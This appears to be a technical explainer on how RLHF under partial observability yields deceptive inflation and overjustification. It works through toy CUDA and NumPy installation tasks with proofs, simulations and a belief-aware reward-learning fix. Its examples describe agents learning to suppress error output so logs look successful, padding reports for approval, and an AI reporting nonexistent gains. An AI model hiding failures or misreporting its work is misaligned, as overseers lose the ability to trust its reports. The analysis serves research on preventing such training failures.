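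A policy π shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy π_ref if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The human overestimates π more than they overestimate π_ref, and π looks better to them overall.

A policy π shows **overjustification** if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The human underestimates it less, but it is actually worse.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, gave Filan everyday examples of deceptive inflation and overjustification. In the first, a child whose parents have told him to clean the house wants to go out and play, so he sweeps the dirt under the couch, making the house look cleaner than it is. In the second, the child does clean the house, but he keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents can see him working. This makes the cleaning take longer and disturbs his parents, who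 are trying to watch television.

In the table above, suppressing CUDA errors is an example of deceptive inflation. Compared with ordinary logging, it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 5.

The NumPy task can produce overjustification. Suppose that p = 0.5 and r = 1, and that when the log ends after Python, the human gives a quiet success a probability of d = 0.1. They then value that log at 1.5. The default installation is truly worth 3, but its apparent value is 0.75. The verbose installation's true and apparent values are both 2.5, so naive training selects it. This reduces the average underestimation error from 2.25 to 0, but the human has to read a long report they didn't want.

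The name comes from the overjustification effect in psychology, in which people who receive an outside reward for a task lose their own motivation to do it. The resemblance is loose, because the agent here has no earlier motivation to lose.

Overjustification is less clearly a serious problem. Filan objected that he would quite like a robot that takes trouble to keep him informed. Emmons agreed that it isn't necessarily a new danger and described it as a conflict between people's desire for good work and their desire to know what the agent did. He also accepted Filan's suggestion that it is a kind of tax on caution, which arises because people won't simply trust the agent. In the NumPy task, the tax is r for every successful installation.

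### Why at least one of them must occur

Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 connects these definitions to training. If observations are deterministic, a policy π_obs that maximises J_obs but not J shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy π* that maximises J but not J_obs.

The proof starts from a single trajectory. If the human overestimates it, E⁺(ξ) is the whole gap between apparent and true return, and E⁻(ξ) is zero. If they underestimate it, E⁻(ξ) is the size of the gap and E⁺(ξ) is zero. If they value it correctly, both are zero. In every case,

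E⁺(ξ) − E⁻(ξ) = G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ)

Averaging both sides over the trajectories that a policy produces gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Now compare the two policies. Since π_obs maximises J_obs and π* does not, J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*). Since π* maximises J and π_obs does not, J(π_obs) < J(π*). The difference J_obs − J is therefore larger for π_obs, and so is Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. Rearranging,

[ Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*) ] + [ Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs) ] > 0

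Two numbers with a positive sum can't both be zero or negative. If the overestimation error has risen, π_obs also looks better than π*, so it meets the definition of deceptive inflation. If the underestimation error has fallen, π_obs is also truly worse than π*, so it meets the definition of overjustification. ∎

The theorem requires that π* does not also maximise J_obs, but the version in Lang and colleagues' appendix leaves this requirement out. Suppose p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 5/6. The human then values a driver-only log at −4, the same as a visible failure, so suppressing errors and ordinary logging have the same apparent value of 3.5. Training might settle on suppression, which is worse by 0.5 and raises the overestimation error from 0 to 0.5. But suppression fits neither definition, because it doesn't look better than ordinary logging and the underestimation error is zero for both.

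*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a minimum amount of evaluation error, defined as J_obs − J. A worse policy can be rated highest only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the true value lost. In the CUDA example with h = 1/3, the true value falls by 0.5 and the rating rises by 1.5, so the evaluation error rises by 2. Li and colleagues use this rise to calculate how large a penalty for exposed deception would have to be to remove the incentive to deceive.

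The proof does not depend on how π_obs was produced. RLHF matters only because it leads to a policy that maximises J_obs. If someone tried several finished agents and kept the one whose logs looked best, the same two possibilities would apply whenever they had rejected a better agent. Emmons also expected the trade-off to apply to any process that maximises how good people believe the outcome is, but he wanted to check the mathematics first.

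### Whether this counts as deception

Neither definition refers to what the agent knows or wants. An agent that tries commands at random and gets better ratings whenever `2> /dev/null` is present can learn to inflate its performance without representing the human's beliefs. Emmons told Filan that he and his coauthors deliberately chose a definition that didn't depend on the agent's internal processes.

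Lang and colleagues justify the word "deceptive" with a definition from an earlier survey of AI deception, which is systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. The rise in overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents the other goal. They acknowledge that other researchers also require intention. They also distinguish their result from deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which an AI system pretends to share people's goals while planning to take over later.

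A definition of deception that does not require intention can give odd results. Emmons considered a robot that opens a refrigerator door, and a human who for some reason concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The overestimation error and the apparent value both rise, so the robot meets the formal definition, although few people would say that it had deceived anyone. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best for policies produced by optimisation. If opening the door earned the robot more approval, training would reinforce that behaviour, and calling it deception would seem more natural.

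Whether an agent counts as deceptive also depends on the reference policy. An agent that stands still never tells the human which name is on page 79 of the phone book, but that isn't deceptive here because only errors in beliefs about return count. Filan raised a harder case, in which the truly best policy happens to teach the human a great deal. A less informative agent could then count as deceptive merely because it teaches the human less. Emmons said that he and his coauthors considered allowing any reference policy, but decided against it because changing the policy altered the meaning of the definition so much.

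### Misjudged policies and bad policies

A policy can be overestimated and still be the best one available. Lang and colleagues show this with a choice between four actions, a to d, where the human can't tell outcome a from b or outcome c from d, and considers the two outcomes in each pair equally likely. Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0, and action a produces outcome a half the time and outcome d the other half. Action a is then worth 5 on average, and action b is worth 6. Naive training also picks b, because the human values its outcome at 8, the average of 10 and 6. The human overestimates b by 2, but there is no deceptive inflation, since b is the best policy.

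The reverse is also possible. Suppose outcomes a, b, c and d are worth 10, −100, 6 and 4, and action d accidentally produces outcome b 1% of the time. The human can't distinguish outcome a from b, so a now looks terrible and training picks c. Action c looks worth 5 but is worth 6, which is still less than a.

If outcome d is worth 12 instead of 4, training still picks c, again because it avoids any risk of the outcomes that look terrible. But c now looks worth 9, so the human overestimates it. The best policy is to take action d, despite the small risk. Compared with that policy, c shows both failures, because the overestimation error rises and the underestimation error falls. The comparison with the best policy therefore matters more than whether the human overestimates the chosen action.

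An agent may also distort the human's view of things it did not cause, such as a bad starting state. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, chance decides whether the agent starts in state a, b or c. From a it can go to b or straight to c, and from b it always moves to c, where it stays. The human can recognise c but can't tell a from b. Suppose that a is worth −10, b is worth 2 and c is worth 0, without discounting. An agent that starts in a should pass through b, for a return of −8 instead of −10. But the human would then see two unclear states in a row and know that it started in a. If it goes straight to c, the human sees only one unclear state, so it may have started in a or b. A human who considers these equally likely estimates the return at −4. An agent trained to maximise the human's estimate therefore goes straight to c, which lowers its real return by 2.

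With the signs reversed, so that a is worth 10 and b is worth −2, the agent gives up reward to reveal its good luck. Going straight to c is worth 10, but the human values it at 4. Passing through b is worth 8, and the human values it correctly, so naive training selects the detour.

Even a rater who compared logs more cleverly could not always prevent such failures. Suppose actions a, b and c normally lead to outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, but c leads to a's outcome 1% of the time. Suppose also that the outcomes of b and c leave the same log. Action c is best, but naive learning must give those two outcomes the same return, however the rater compares logs. If that return is higher than the return for a's outcome, the agent picks b, which never risks a's outcome. If it is lower, the agent picks a. If the returns are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer c.

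## How the human's prior changes which behaviour is learned

Most of the error-hiding examples so far used a suspicion of h = 1/3. A human with a different prior would give different ratings, and naive learning might then select a different policy. In some versions of the two installation tasks, a human who is suspicious enough gets the best policy, but in others no level of suspicion or trust leads to it.

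### How much suspicion stops error-hiding

Take the CUDA task with p above 1/3, so that the human wants the agent to attempt the installation with ordinary logging. Lang and colleagues derive the suspicion at which naive learning starts to select that policy. The apparent values of the three policies that install the driver are

suppress errors: J_obs = 11p + (1 − p) · (1 − h(5 + r))

ordinary logging: J_obs = 11p + (1 − p) · (−4)

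stop after the driver: J_obs = 1 − h(5 + r)

The first two differ only when the installation fails. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − p) · (5 − h(5 + r))

Suppressing errors therefore looks better than ordinary logging when h is below 5/(5 + r), and worse when h is above it. Stopping after the driver never looks best, because its apparent value is at most 1 and ordinary logging is worth more than 1 when p exceeds 1/3. Policies that skip the driver look even worse.

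The threshold does not depend on p, the chance of success. A successful installation earns 11 under either command, so the comparison depends only on whether the human prefers a driver-only log to a visible failure. Changing p affects how often that comparison matters, but not its result.

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A Bayesian human's odds of a hidden failure to an honest stop are w_H(1 − p) to w_T, and these must exceed 5 to r. The prior must therefore be lopsided, with more than 5/(r(1 − p)) times as much weight on hiding as on stopping.

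| Penalty r for concealment | Suspicion needed | Weight on hiding relative to stopping, p = 0.5 | The same, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 3.3 |

At p = 0.5 and r = 1, the human has to think, before seeing any log, that hiding is ten times as likely as stopping. This ratio has to be higher if the installation is more reliable, as the last column shows.

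The more a human minds concealment, the smaller the chance of a hidden failure that will make a log look bad to them. This limits the damage from hiding, but the damage can still be large. Hiding lowers the human's average reward by (1 − p)r. With h = 1/3, naive learning selects hiding for every r below 10. When r is just under 10 and p = 0.5, the true value of hiding is about −1.5, compared with 3.5 for ordinary logging.

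It is not yet known whether trainers could move raters' priors that far. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports that priming people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed their preferences, but the study did not examine beliefs about what the agent might have hidden.

### When the agent should not attempt the installation

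When p is below 1/3, the best policy is to install the driver and stop, and no value of h leads naive learning to it. The gap in apparent value between suppressing errors and stopping is

p · (10 + h(5 + r))

which is positive for every h as long as CUDA can succeed at all. An agent that stops always leaves the driver-only log. An agent that suppresses errors leaves that same log when it fails and a success message when it doesn't, so it can only look better. Here are the numbers for p = 0.1 and r = 1.

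| After installing the driver | True value | Apparent value, h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| CUDA, errors suppressed | −3.4 | 2 | −0.7 | −2.86 |
| CUDA, ordinary logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Increased suspicion hurts the honest agent that stops more than any other, because it affects every log that agent leaves but only nine in ten of the logs from the agent that hides its errors. Once h passes 5/6, the learned policy switches from stopping to an open attempt that will probably fail, because the human would suspect an agent that stopped of having made an attempt in secret. The open attempt is 0.9 better for the human than a concealed one but 3.5 worse than stopping.

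Lang and colleagues classify the open attempt as overjustification and the concealed one as deceptive inflation. By their definitions, the concealed attempt is also overjustification whenever h is above zero. At h = 0.5, the concealed attempt avoids the underestimation error of 3 that the stopping agent would incur, and it has a lower true value than stopping.

### Trust and distrust in the NumPy task

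In the NumPy task, the belief that matters is d, the probability the human gives to a quiet success when the log ends after Python. Suppose p is above 1/6, so that the human wants the default installation. The apparent values are

stop after Python: J_obs = 1 + 5d

default installation: J_obs = p(1 + 5d)

verbose installation: J_obs = p(6 − r)

The default installation can never win, since its apparent value is p times that of stopping. When it succeeds, it leaves the same log as an agent that never tried, and when it fails it leaves an error message. Naive learning therefore chooses between the two wrong policies, and it selects stopping when d is above

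q = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

and verbose logging when d is below q. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, q is 0.3. A human who trusts the agent more than that gets one that never attempts NumPy, which is worth 1 instead of 3. One who trusts it less gets the long reports, worth 2.5. In this version of the task, too much trust costs four times as much as too little.

A Bayesian human with an even prior is close to the boundary at d = 0.3. If they give the default installation and stopping equal weight, d is 1/3 and the agent learns to stop. If they give the default installation less than 6/7 of the weight they give stopping, d falls below 0.3 and the agent learns to log verbosely. Two raters whose priors differ this little would probably describe their expectations of the agent in the same words, but training on one rater's choices would produce an agent worth 1, and training on the other's an agent worth 2.5.

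If r is large enough, q becomes negative and the agent never learns to use verbose logging. At p = 0.5, this happens when r exceeds 4. The agent then stops after Python, no matter how little the human trusts it.

### Simulations of the two thresholds

Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds by training agents on choices from a simulated human. They fixed p at 0.5, varied r and the human's belief (h in one task, d in the other), and used only naive learning. The learner kept one reward for each state and used logistic regression to fit these rewards to the human's exact choice probabilities. The CUDA task has 28 pairs of distinct trajectories, and the standard training run made 113,400 updates. Lang and colleagues then found what the agent would do by using value iteration, which computes the best policy for known rewards and dynamics.

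In the CUDA task, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, it matched the prediction except in four cases, where the agent logged verbosely although the theory predicted it would stop. A separate CUDA run with p = 0.1 and h = 0.9 produced the open, ill-advised attempt in all ten repetitions.

Lang and colleagues do not explain the four mismatches, but they probably arise because the formula for q assumes a learner that can fit any function of the whole trajectory, whereas the simulated learner had to build its returns from state rewards. State rewards can reproduce G_obs in the CUDA task, but in the NumPy task they can do so only if d is zero.

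The learner has to compromise on a single reward for failure, which shifts the threshold. An ordinary least-squares fit to the six observation returns, with p = 0.5 and r = 1, slightly undervalues stopping after Python and slightly overvalues a failure after Python. The switch from verbose logging to stopping then happens at d = 0.48 instead of 0.3. Logistic regression weights the errors differently, so the shift would differ in size, but its direction matches all four mismatches.

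The simulations confirm the algebra and show that its result can still hold when the learner has a restricted form. The experimenters set h and d by hand, so the simulations don't show how real raters form beliefs. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified this way do not transfer to agents that act and write freely.

### A human who knows the policy

In the best case, the human knows the agent's exact policy π and, as mentioned earlier, rates it correctly on average. To see why, write b(ξ′|o, π) for this human's belief. The average rating is

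J_obs(π) = Σ P(o | π) · b(ξ′|o, π) · G(ξ′), summed over all logs o and trajectories ξ′

By Bayes' rule, P(o | π) · b(ξ′|o, π) equals P(ξ′ | π) · P(o | ξ′). The probabilities P(o | ξ′) sum to one over the logs, which leaves the sum of P(ξ′ | π) · G(ξ′), which is J(π). This holds however uninformative the logs are. Lang and colleagues point out that this human could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the policy's expected return directly.

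Because each policy needs its own h, being right about the agents as a group isn't enough. Suppose half of the agents stop after the driver and half suppress errors, and the human knows this. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, their suspicion is correctly 1/3. They rate the stopping agents at −1 and the hiding agents at 5, for an average of 2, which is also the average of the true values, 1 and 3. But they underrate every stopping agent by 2 and overrate every hiding agent by 2. Training responds to the difference between the policies, so even a perfectly calibrated human would teach the agent to hide errors.

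The same distinction explains the earlier three-action example, in which naive learning never prefers the best action, c, because c's usual outcome leaves the same log as b's. Lang and colleagues assume only that the two choice probabilities in each pair add up to one, so the result covers every belief and every choice rule. A human who knew the policy could rate both policies correctly by valuing the shared log at 10 when the agent picks c and at 1 when it picks b. A choice rule based on logs alone cannot give the same log two different values.

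### Beliefs that go out of date

Training changes the policy, so a human who knew the policy at the start will not know it at the end. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, and each may see only part of the world. If the assistant's policy is fixed, knowing that policy and the rules of the game is enough for the human to have calibrated beliefs about the state of the world. If the assistant updates its policy between rounds, knowing the rules of the game, the initial policy and the update rule is enough. A calibrated prior over policies can stand in for exact knowledge.

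This is a lot to ask of a rater in RLHF. The update depends on the ratings, so the rater would have to predict how their own answers will change the agent.

A more realistic rater might notice what the agent has been doing and adjust before the next round. Suppose p = 0.5, r = 1, and the rater starts with complete trust.

| Round | Suspicion h | Errors suppressed | Ordinary logging | Stop after the driver | Policy learned |
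|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | Suppress errors |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | −5 | Ordinary logging |

In the first round, the human takes a driver-only log as an honest stop, and the agent learns to suppress errors. Someone discovers this, so in the second round the human takes a driver-only log as a concealed failure. That belief is correct for the current agent, and training moves the agent to ordinary logging, which is the best policy.

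From then on, every log contains either a CUDA success or a CUDA error. The driver-only log no longer appears, so Bayes' rule no longer determines h, the human's suspicion of that log. Ordinary logging still looks at least as good as hiding errors as long as h stays at or above 5/6, but the human no longer receives any evidence for that suspicion. A new rater, or one who has come to regard the agent as honest, might set h to zero, and the next round of training would then teach the agent to hide errors again.

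Occasional random actions during training would bring back the log but might not restore the human's suspicion. Suppose an agent that normally logs openly sometimes stops by accident and equally often hides errors by accident. A human who learns from these accidents correctly arrives at h = 1/3, and at that level of suspicion the agent goes back to hiding errors. Accidental hiding would have to be ten times as common as accidental stopping to prevent this.

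*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) analyses this kind of repeated training using performative stability, a concept from the study of predictions that influence what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if optimising the agent against it, and then retraining on the new agent's behaviour, yields the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges quickly to such a model under certain conditions, but according to the paper, RLHF generally fails one of them because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy. In the CUDA task, moving h from just above 5/6 to just below it has this effect.

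The process can settle on a policy that is not the best one. At p = 0.1, the same two rounds lead from hiding to open attempts, which are worth −2.5. If an agent always stopped, the human would trust it fully (h = 0), and the next round would teach it to hide errors.

The NumPy task has a similar problem. A fully trusting human (d = 1) values stopping after Python at 6, the default installation at 3 and verbose logging at 2.5, so the agent stops. Once the human realises that the agent isn't installing anything, d falls to 0 and the agent switches to verbose logging, which the human values at 2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. The default installation would be better still, but it cannot last, because if the agent always used it, the human would be right to read silence as success. The next round of training would then reward an agent that stayed silent without installing anything.

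### Scepticism in disclosure games

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than a buyer and decides what to reveal. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who earns commission on what the buyer purchases. He can conceal any piece of data about the product but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

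Suppose products are worth 1, 2 or 3 to the buyer, equally often, and no seller reveals anything. The buyer expects a value of 2, so sellers of products worth 3 gain by revealing their value. The remaining products are then worth 1.5 on average, so sellers of products worth 2 reveal theirs too. The buyer can then infer that a product is worth 1 if its seller reveals nothing.

The CUDA task gives a similar result when p is above 1/3. Ordinary logging is the better choice for the agent if the human assigns a probability above 5/(5 + r) to failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

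Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can detect when the salesman withholds something, but the human in the CUDA task cannot detect this. An agent that stopped after the driver has no CUDA result to disclose, and its log is identical to the log of an agent that concealed a failure. When p is below 1/3, a sceptical human therefore penalises the best policy and pushes the agent to attempt CUDA when it should not.

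Milgrom also assumes that communication is free. In the NumPy task, the only way to prove a success is the verbose report, which lowers the human's reward by r. Scepticism does produce disclosure, but the human would have preferred a success without the report. When Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, Emmons pointed out that the economic signal lowers the sender's own payoff. Here the report lowers the human's reward, while the agent gets a higher rating.

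The rule against misreporting holds in both installation tasks because Lang and colleagues make the log depend only on the machine's state. They mention but do not study systems that tell people directly about the results of their own actions, such as an AI asset manager that reports nonexistent gains to its client. Being sceptical about missing log lines would not protect a person from such false reports.

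The buyer's scepticism is also part of an equilibrium, in which each side responds to the other's strategy, whereas a rater's suspicion comes from whatever prior they bring to the task. Naive learning treats the resulting ratings as facts about what the human values, so raters need to have the right level of suspicion while the trainers collect the comparisons.

An agent can have a reason to reveal errors even if the human isn't sceptical, provided it gains from the human's decisions rather than their approval. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, logging is off by default and a CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, they run it only if the installation succeeded,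 and get 0.5 on average. The assistant shares this payoff, so its best policy is to switch logging on.

Under the same shared payoff, leaving out information can help the human. In another of the paper's examples, the human picks a CUDA version from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software. If the assistant has no other way to tell the human, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The human would then choose correctly by trusting the shortened list, and would be wrong to assume that the assistant was hiding the best versions.

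## Fitting the reward with the human's belief built in

A naive learner goes wrong because its model of the human's choices leaves out the log. **Belief-aware learning** fits a reward to the same choices, with the belief matrix B included in the choice model. The learner starts with a reward model R_θ, a function with adjustable parameters θ that gives each state a reward. In the installation tasks this can simply be a list with one number per state. Lang and colleagues describe how to train it on pairs of logs o and o′ that the human has compared:

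1. Add up the rewards along each trajectory to get its return, G_θ = Γ(R_θ).
2. Multiply by B to get the observation return of each log.
3. Apply the sigmoid to the difference, which gives the predicted choice probability P_θ(o ≻ o′) = σ( β · ((B·G_θ)(o) − (B·G_θ)(o′)) ).
4. Adjust θ to lower the cross-entropy loss on the human's choices.

With μ = 1 if the human picked o and μ = 0 if they picked o′, the loss over N comparisons is

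L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ [ μ · ln P_θ(o ≻ o′) + (1 − μ) · ln(1 − P_θ(o ≻ o′)) ]

This is the usual loss for reward models, and only the second step is new. After fitting the reward, the trainers look for the policy with the highest average G_θ over the trajectories it actually produces. They use the belief matrix B only to interpret the human's choices, so the agent is rewarded for what it did rather than for what a human would infer from its log.

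A single training step shows the difference from naive learning. Suppose all the learner's rewards start at zero in the CUDA task with r = 1, h = 1/3 and β = 0.2. The human prefers a driver-only log to one with a visible CUDA failure 65% of the time, while the learner predicts 50%. Training reduces this gap by changing each state's reward in proportion to the difference in expected visits between the two logs. The human expects the driver-only log to reflect 1/3 of a visit to the hidden failure and 5/3 visits to the end state. They expect the other log to reflect one visit to the visible failure and one to the end state. Training therefore adds 1 point to the hidden failure's reward and 2 to the end state's for every 3 it subtracts from the visible failure's. A naive learner would have added all 3 points to the hidden failure if the agent had in fact hidden one.

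Lang and colleagues prove in Proposition C.5 that, with unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that reproduce the human's choice probabilities. The result requires that every possible log appears in the comparisons, that R_θ can represent any reward function, and that the learner knows both β and B. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because someone has to write B down or train a model to predict it. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic to specify beliefs over whole trajectories. Even with the correct B, several reward functions may fit equally well but lead to different policies.

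### What the choices determine

Some changes to the returns cancel out when the human averages over trajectories. If the human thinks two trajectories are equally likely to have produced a log, raising one return by 5 and lowering the other by 5 doesn't change the log's observation return. The **kernel** of B (ker B) is the set of all changes to the return function that B maps to zero for every log. Whenever two trajectories always produce the same log, there are fewer logs than trajectories, so the kernel contains nonzero changes.

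A change in the kernel matters only if the human's values could differ in that way. When returns are sums of state rewards, not every return function is possible. In the CUDA task, for example, installing the driver must add the same amount to the return whether the agent then stops or fails visibly. The **image** of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of state rewards can produce.

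The **ambiguity** is the overlap of the two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2, the identifiability theorem mentioned earlier, states that a return function G̃ leads to the same choice probabilities as the true G exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G′ lies in the ambiguity and c is a constant.

To prove this, suppose first that G̃ and G lead to the same choices. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so the two functions must give the same difference in observation return between any two logs. B·G̃ and B·G can then differ only by some constant c that is the same for every log. Each row of B sums to one, so B turns a constant return of c into an observation return of c. It follows that

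B · (G̃ − G − c) = 0

and G̃ − G − c lies in the kernel of B. It also lies in the image of Γ, because G̃ and G both come from state rewards, and so does the constant (in the installation tasks, a reward of c/4 in each of the four states a trajectory passes through). Call this difference G′, and the formula follows.

For the other direction, suppose that G̃ = G + G′ + c. Multiplying by B removes G′ and leaves B·G + c. The constant cancels when the human compares two logs, so the choice probabilities are the same. ∎

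If the human sees everything, B is the identity matrix, so its kernel contains only zero. The theorem then reduces to the earlier result that comparisons determine the return up to a constant.

### A test by matrix rank

The trainers can measure the ambiguity before they collect any comparisons, because it depends on B and Γ but not on the human's rewards. The **rank** of a matrix is the number of independent ways in which its output can vary. The rank of Γ counts the independent ways in which state rewards can change the returns, and the rank of the product BΓ counts how many of these still show up in the observation returns. The number of independent directions in the ambiguity is therefore

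rank(Γ) − rank(BΓ)

| | CUDA task | NumPy task |
|---|---|---|
| States | 7 | 6 |
| Trajectories | 8 | 6 |
| Logs | 5 | 5 |
| Rank of Γ | 6 | 5 |
| Rank of BΓ | 4 | 5 |
| Ambiguous directions | 2 | 0 |

The NumPy figures are for a human who gives a quiet success some positive probability d. In both tasks, the rank of Γ is one less than the number of states, because raising the start state's reward by 3 and lowering every other state's reward by 1 leaves all returns unchanged.

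That change is an example of the potential shaping that Skalse and colleagues studied, and it does not affect which policy is best. But a change in the ambiguity can affect which policy is best, because it raises some returns relative to others. Collecting more comparisons of the same logs doesn't help distinguish the two return functions, because the human would make the same choices under either one.

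### Why the NumPy task leaves no ambiguity

The human in the NumPy task can't tell a quiet success from an agent that stopped after Python, because both produce the same log. With d = 0.1, that log's observation return stays the same if the return of stopping rises by 1 and the return of a quiet success falls by 9, since 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 9 = 0. This change is in the kernel of B, but no state rewards can produce it, because three other logs already determine the return of stopping after Python.

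An empty log means that the agent stopped at once, for a return of 0. A NumPy error without Python has a return of −1, and a NumPy error after Python has a return of 0. Comparing the two errors shows that Python adds 1. An agent that installs Python and stops must therefore be worth 1 more than one that stops at once:

0 + (0 − (−1)) = 1

When d = 0.1, the log that ends after Python has an observation return of 1.5. The learner can now solve 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · x = 1.5 to find that a quiet success has a return of x = 6. At p = 0.5 and r = 1, it therefore picks the default installation, whereas a naive learner with the same data would pick verbose logging.

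If d were zero, no rating would depend on the value of a quiet success, so the learner could not recover it. A small positive d passes the rank test but requires a lot of data. The learner divides by d to find x, so at d = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the estimated observation return becomes an error of 1 in the value of a quiet success. The bound in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* includes errors in the learner's own belief, a sampling error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and an error from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons give little information about some direction.

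The NumPy calculation also depends on the human valuing a trajectory as the sum of its states' values. Someone who dislikes half-finished jobs might value stopping after Python at less than this sum. We could then no longer work out its return from the other three logs, and the ambiguity would come back. Lang and Forré, whose theory allows such values, find the same kind of ambiguity in models built on features.

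Differences in timing can supply the missing information too. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the human recognises one state but can't tell two others apart, and knows how the agent moves between them. Suppose the agent leaves the first hidden state with probability 0.8 at each step and the second with probability 0.2, and is equally likely to enter either. A human who sees one unclear step followed by the recognisable state thinks the agent was in the first hidden state with probability 0.8. After two unclear steps, they consider both hidden states equally likely, since 0.2 · 0.8 equals 0.8 · 0.2. If the recognisable state is worth 0 and the two observation returns are 8 and 10, the hidden rewards x and y satisfy

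0.8x + 0.2y = 8 and 0.5 · 2x + 0.5 · 2y = 10

The only solution is x = 10 and y = 0, so the learner can work out a separate value for each state even though it cannot directly tell the two apart from any log.

### Why the CUDA task stays ambiguous

A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The human's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the human's belief. Suppose that when the human sees a success, they believe there is a probability of k = 0.9 that the agent used ordinary logging. If the reward for a success with ordinary logging falls by 1 and the reward for a success with suppressed errors rises by 9, the human's feedback stays the same, because 0.9 · (−1) + 0.1 · 9 = 0.

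It does change the best policy. The two kinds of success are now worth 10 and 20 instead of 11 each. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, ordinary logging appears to be worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · (−4) = 3, while suppressing errors appears to be worth 0.5 · 20 + 0.5 · (−5) = 7.5. The learner has the right belief matrix and fits every choice perfectly, but it trains the agent to hide errors. A change a little over a tenth as large would also have made suppressing errors look better than ordinary logging.

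The possible damage has no upper limit because, however much the human dislikes concealment, some reward function that fits their choices gives suppressed successes enough value to outweigh that dislike. If h = 1/3, naive learning stops selecting error-hiding once r exceeds 10, but a belief-aware learner that settles on the wrong reward function can select it at any r.

The second ambiguous direction involves the logs with no mention of CUDA. With h = 1/3, the learner can lower the returns of both trajectories in which the agent stops by 1 and raise the returns of both hidden failures by 2. These changes cancel in the human's average. The learner can produce them with state rewards, for example by subtracting 1 from the reward at the start and adding 3 at the hidden failure, 1 at the visible failure and 1 at each kind of success.

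Doubling this change turns the true return function into G_obs, the one a naive learner infers. It lowers the return for stopping after the driver from 1 to −1 and raises the return for a hidden failure after the driver from −5 to −1. The naive learner's mistaken rewards therefore also minimise the belief-aware loss. If the trainers started from those rewards and switched to this loss, the data would not move the learner away from them. In the NumPy task, by contrast, no state rewards can reproduce G_obs exactly, so the belief-aware loss rules out G_obs.

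This second ambiguity exists only because the example uses the same suspicion h for the empty log and the driver-only log. The Bayesian human described earlier had a suspicion of 1/2 for the empty log and 1/3 for the driver-only log, which gives observation returns of −3 and −1. Comparing the two visible failures shows that the driver accounts for 1 of the 2 points between these returns. The remaining 1 must come from the 1/6 difference in suspicion, so an honest stop is worth 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6 more than a hidden failure, which is the true gap of 5 + r. Using a single h matters little for naive learning, but it removes information that a belief-aware learner could have used.

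The ambiguity between the two kinds of success would remain. The trainers could remove it by assuming that the human values a success equally under either command. That happens to be true here, but the trainers could not learn it from the comparisons.

### An experiment with a simulated human

Lang and colleagues tested the procedure on four settings of the installation tasks, with r = 1 throughout. They used the same simulated human and training set-up as in their tests of naive learning. The table gives the true values of the policies after the first package is in place.

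| Setting | Naive learning | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Suppress errors: 3 | Suppress errors: 3 | Ordinary logging: 3.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Ordinary logging: −2.5 | Stop: 1 | Stop: 1 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.9 | Stop: 1 | Default logging: 3 | Default logging: 3 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | Verbose logging: 2.5 | Default logging: 3 | Default logging: 3 |

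Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four settings, while naive learning found it in none. Each result was the same in all ten training runs.

In all three successes, the human would rate the better agent lower than the naive one. In the third setting, for example, the default installation has an apparent value of 2.75, while stopping has an apparent value of 5.5. A company that compared the two training methods by the approval ratings of the finished agents would pick the naive method in all three cases.

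The theory predicts both NumPy results, since that task has no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first CUDA setting to the ambiguity. The second CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck.

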